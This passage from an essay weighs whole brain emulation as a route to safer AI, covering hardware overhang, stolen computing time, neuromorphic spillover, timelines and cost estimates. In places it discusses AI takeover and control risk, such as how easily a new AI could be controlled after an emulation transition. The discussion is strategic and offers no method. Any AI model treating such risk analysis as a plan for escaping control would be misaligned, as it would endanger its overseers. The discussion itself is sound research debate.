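How dangerous emulation would be also depends on how powerful computers are when it arrives. Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, begin with an argument by Moravec and others that computers would soon exceed the brain's processing power, that the software for human-level AI would probably follow within two decades, and that human-level AI would therefore probably exist before 2060. But the software may prove harder to develop, in which case computers would keep getting cheaper in the meantime and an enormous number of copies of the first working program could run immediately. Writers on AI call this surplus of computing power a hardware overhang.

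Sandberg, blogging as Anders3 (2010), pointed out that emulation could have the same problem if neuroscience were the last obstacle, as in the roadmap's sudden scenario. If chip prices kept falling at the recent rate, $1 billion would run one level 5 emulation in 2032 and a thousand in 2049.

In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) conclude that emulation would probably be safer if it were developed sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. They also suggest, less firmly, that researchers should scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them. Many scans would then be available when the first emulation software worked, so the emulated population would start out larger, and presumably more varied than if it were copied from one person.

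That second suggestion looks less plausible now. Few people would fund or volunteer for a large collection of expensive, destructive scans before anyone knew what a scan had to record.

Eckersley and Sandberg also thought that the danger depended on computer security. An emulation is a program, so anyone who steals computing time can run more copies of it. They considered emulation comparatively safe if owners could protect their processors, but expected it to be more likely to destabilise relations between states if computing time was easy to steal. A country that broke into a rival's data centres could enlarge its own workforce or army and shrink the rival's in the same attack, so each side would have a reason to strike first.

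Whether publishing the methods would make emulation safer also depends on computer security. If operators can keep the computers secure, publication would help because no single group would have the technology to itself. If computers are hopelessly insecure, publication may make things worse by giving attackers the software as well. Eckersley and Sandberg tentatively favoured open science and free software.

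The size of an early emulation supports the case for starting early. A thief would have to take over tens of thousands of linked GPUs to run a single copy, and the owner would notice. Once an emulation fits on a few machines, a thief could hide a copy in an ordinary office.

### The neuromorphic objection

All of this assumes that emulation research would lead to emulations. It might lead to a different kind of AI first.

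To emulate a brain, neuroscientists have to learn how each type of neuron responds to its inputs and how its synapses change with experience. They will learn this gradually, starting with whatever is easiest to study, and may understand how a patch of cortex learns long before they can copy a person. A company could then build that learning rule into an AI system without scanning anybody. The system might have some of the brain's abilities, but it would have no particular person's motives, and its makers might not understand it well enough to control it. In *The Conversation*, Bostrom wrote that attempts at emulation would "probably spill over into neuromorphic AI" before they produced even a crude human mind.

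Salamon identified three inputs to emulation: better computers, brain imaging and computational neuroscience. She thought neuroscience was the most likely bottleneck and that funders could help with it, but all three inputs would also speed up brain-like AI. Of all the parts of the plan, she was least sure about whether anyone could make emulation come first.

A reader of the 2011 report doubted that neuromorphic AI would be easier than emulation. The reader argued that working models of neurons would leave engineers about as far from AI as transistors do, because they would still have to discover how to arrange them. Someone else replied that evolution has already optimised neurons for building intelligence, and that engineers can study a working brain to see how they fit together, perhaps starting with its simpler subsystems. The reply seems right that a working example would help, but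 it does not show how much.

*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful by default* restates the objection in terms of "partial" emulations, which reproduce some of what makes human brains powerful without reproducing a whole person. According to the post, solving all the problems of emulation would be very good for humanity, but solving 5% to 95% of them would be "quite bad", and a project is much more likely to end in that range than to finish. One secret, well-funded project might avoid the danger by finishing before anybody else could use its partial results, but the post treats a leak-proof laboratory as implausible.

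The post also criticises using machine learning to fill gaps in the biological data. When modellers do not know some property of a circuit, they can train the model until it performs the right task, as Lappalainen and colleagues did with the fly's visual system. This is a good way to study a fly, but in a human emulation the trained parts might not work as the person's brain did. Such an emulation might become more capable but less human, and its makers would have shown AI companies how to do the same.

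Sandberg had replied early, in his 2010 blog post, that if AI was held back by a lack of knowledge, then insights from emulation that triggered AI development would probably be good, because AI would arrive while computers were still slow and people would have longer to adjust. He accepted that emulation would hasten AI and disputed only that the result would be worse. The argument was reasonable in 2010, but AI now runs on an enormous scale on the computers it assumed would be slow.

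Another reply defends a 2023 argument by Steven Byrnes, cited in the post, that mapping the brain's wiring would reduce the risks of AI. The commenter thinks that the cortex runs a fairly uniform learning algorithm, which thousands of small studies already examine, so a complete map would reveal little more about it. Human kindness and other innate drives depend instead on a few thousand distinct groups of neurons deeper in the brain. Researchers describe about ten of these groups a year, so describing them all would take centuries. A wiring map would show which ones to study first, and the results might help designers give an AI motives like compassion. AI companies would gain little from these results, because a system does not need compassion to be powerful.

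The post's author replied that the objection was aimed at projects that want a working human emulation, which would map the cortex too. The author also distrusted arguments of this form, because people have often justified speeding up AI a little for a large gain in safety, with bad results. The commenter agreed about that history but thought researchers should still judge each proposal on its merits.

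The distinction seems sound, because a map of the deeper brain regions and a theory of how the cortex learns have different uses, and a funder could pay for one without the other. But many supporters of brain emulation want its results to spread, so spillover is one of the field's aims as well as a possible accident. In Asimov Press, Schons describes emulation models as a tool for studying nature's computational solutions "so that we might deploy them elsewhere". Sandberg and Bostrom expressed a similar hope in 2008.

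The 2026 memo suggests that the effect is small, estimating that spending $100 million on emulation research would bring advanced AI forward by about a day. AI has advanced with little help from recent neuroscience, and emulation is a small part of neuroscience. That estimate covers the average case, though, while the forum post is about the unlikely case in which the research uncovers a powerful learning algorithm. There is little reason to fear this if current AI methods will soon be enough for AGI, but more if they stall, because a missing idea from the brain could then matter a great deal.

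### Two transitions

If emulation came first, people would still have to face the arrival of other advanced AI. Salamon thinks a world with emulations is unstable, because if human researchers can design AGI, emulated researchers can design it faster. The choice is therefore between going straight to AI and going through two upheavals, first emulation and then AI.

*Superintelligence 27* summarises why Bostrom thought the second transition might be milder. Emulations would already be numerous and fast, so a new AI would have less of an advantage over the minds trying to control it. The group that led in emulation could also extend its lead and develop AI with little interference. But a slower transition would probably leave many competing powers in place, which Bostrom considered a bad outcome. Overall, he judged that emulation probably reduces the risk of the first transition, but that its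 effect on the total risk is unclear once the second is included.

Let p be the chance of getting through the emulation period safely, and q the chance that things go well when other AI follows. The longer route is better if p × q is greater than the chance of success on the direct route, which participants at the 2011 workshop put at roughly 14%. If p is 50%, emulation is the better choice as long as q is above 28%. But for somebody who gives the direct route a 60% chance, q would have to be above 120% at the same p, so no amount of help from emulated researchers could make the longer route worthwhile.

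The value of p is invented, but the comparison shows why people who agree about emulation can disagree about whether to pursue it. The plan appeals mostly to those who expect the direct route to fail. Similarly, the summary of Bostrom's chapter says that promoting emulation looks better to someone pessimistic about humanity's ability to control AI. The 2011 participants were very pessimistic, but they still advised against accelerating emulation because they thought it would make AI arrive sooner.

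### Which would come first

Around 2010 it looked uncertain whether emulation or AI would arrive first. Sandberg and Bostrom's dates for emulation were not far from the 2060 date in the argument that Shulman and Sandberg examined. Only two of the 35 people who answered an informal poll at a Future of Humanity Institute conference in January 2011 implied that human-level machine intelligence was impossible, so most expected some kind of race. There were also doubts about whether emulation could be achieved. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* mentions the physicist Richard Jones, who argues that emulation is infeasible because it would have to simulate molecules.

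By 2023, shorter forecasts for AGI had given those who hoped emulation would arrive before AGI a reason to hurry. According to Foresight Institute, a concerted effort could work only if AGI was not extremely close, extra effort could speed emulation up considerably, and the effort created no new risks or ethical problems.

Some speakers at its Oxfordshire workshop were very optimistic. Robert McIntyre, who had led the preservation of the pig brain, discussed uploading a human within five years, by 2028. He thought that a team could scan every synapse in a brain within a year for under $100 million, and that the kind of neural network behind language models could learn the "structural language" of the brain. Collins and colleagues later estimated that the scan would take 34 years for the same money, and researchers have not yet scanned a whole mouse brain.

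David Dalrymple, whose worm project had ended a decade earlier, presented a plan for uploading on the assumption that AGI was ten years away. He rejected electron microscopy with ordinary membrane stains and favoured expanding the tissue and labelling its receptors with fluorescent antibodies. He proposed experiments on slices of human brain and on organoids, small clumps of brain tissue grown in a dish, to learn how structure determines function. These experiments address the right problem, but the ten-year deadline leaves little room for mistakes.

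The participants voted for the most promising projects, and the winners received development grants of $3,000, $2,000 and $1,000. First prize went to a survey of scanning methods, and third to a project on using brain-computer interfaces, which read or stimulate brain activity, to aid AI safety. Judging by the size of the grants, the field was far from the concerted effort that the plan required.

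Foresight Institute's *2024 Foresight Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop*, held in Berkeley, repeated the safety argument for emulation and extended it to brain-computer interfaces. Its later *Neurotechnology Workshop*, in San Francisco, described neurotechnology as a source of tools that might help people collaborate or compete with AI, and of insights into building "more human-like AGI". Using insights from the brain to improve AI is very close to what participants in the 2011 workshop wanted to avoid.

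The 2026 memo rejects the idea that emulation could arrive before AGI. It forecasts human emulation in the mid-2040s at the earliest, and that generally means simulating a brain for a few seconds, not emulating a particular person who can learn. It expects AGI within 20 years and probably within five to ten, so the two ranges barely overlap. Schons's optimistic dates for emulation are similar, and neither forecast includes the years of testing needed before trusting an emulation with a dangerous job.

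Salamon had considered another order, in which a partly controlled AGI builds emulations and the emulations then help to build something better. According to the memo this would take at least several months, and more realistically over a year, even with a superintelligent AI doing the research. Some steps are too physical to hurry:

- Cultured neurons take one to three months to mature before researchers can use them to study learning rules.
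- Researchers would need to test the method on complete mouse brains, at perhaps two months for each attempt.
- Scanning one human brain within a year would take about 16,000 microscopes, with parts costing $1–2 billion, and 1,000 to 2,000 laboratory workers or robots to replace them.

During that year other AI would keep improving, and each emulation would cost far more to run than an AI doing the same work. The memo also considers using an emulation only as an example of human values for AI designers to consult. This would need fewer copies, but it would still come too late, and language models have already learned a lot about human values from human writing. Designers can also put their questions to biological people.

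The remaining case for emulation involves a pause, in which governments stop the development of more powerful AI and use the time to build emulations. The memo estimates what early funding would be worth in that situation. Suppose the pause has a constant chance h of collapsing each month, and emulations take T months to build. If funding makes them ready Δ months sooner, the chance that those months make the difference is about

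h × Δ × e^(−hT)

This is largest when h = 1/T, where it equals Δ ÷ (2.718 × T). The memo takes T as 12 months and estimates that $100 million spent before AGI would save 0.3 months, which gives at most 0.9%. It lowers this to 0.3% because the pause is unlikely to be exactly the right length. It puts the chance that governments agree on a pause and that emulations turn out to be useful at 1%, and estimates that having them in time would cut existential risk by ten percentage points. Multiplying the three gives a reduction in existential risk of three in a million.

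The result depends heavily on the assumption that AGI already exists and does nearly all the work within a year. If governments paused before AGI existed, human researchers would have to build the emulations over decades, and early funding might save years. With T at 20 years and a saving of two years, the same formula gives at most 3.7%, which is still small but about four times the memo's best case, and makes the investment look less hopeless.

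But such a pause would have to last a long time. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that in July the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, called for delaying superintelligence until 2040. Even if governments agreed, that delay would end several years before the earliest date Schons gives for a human emulation.
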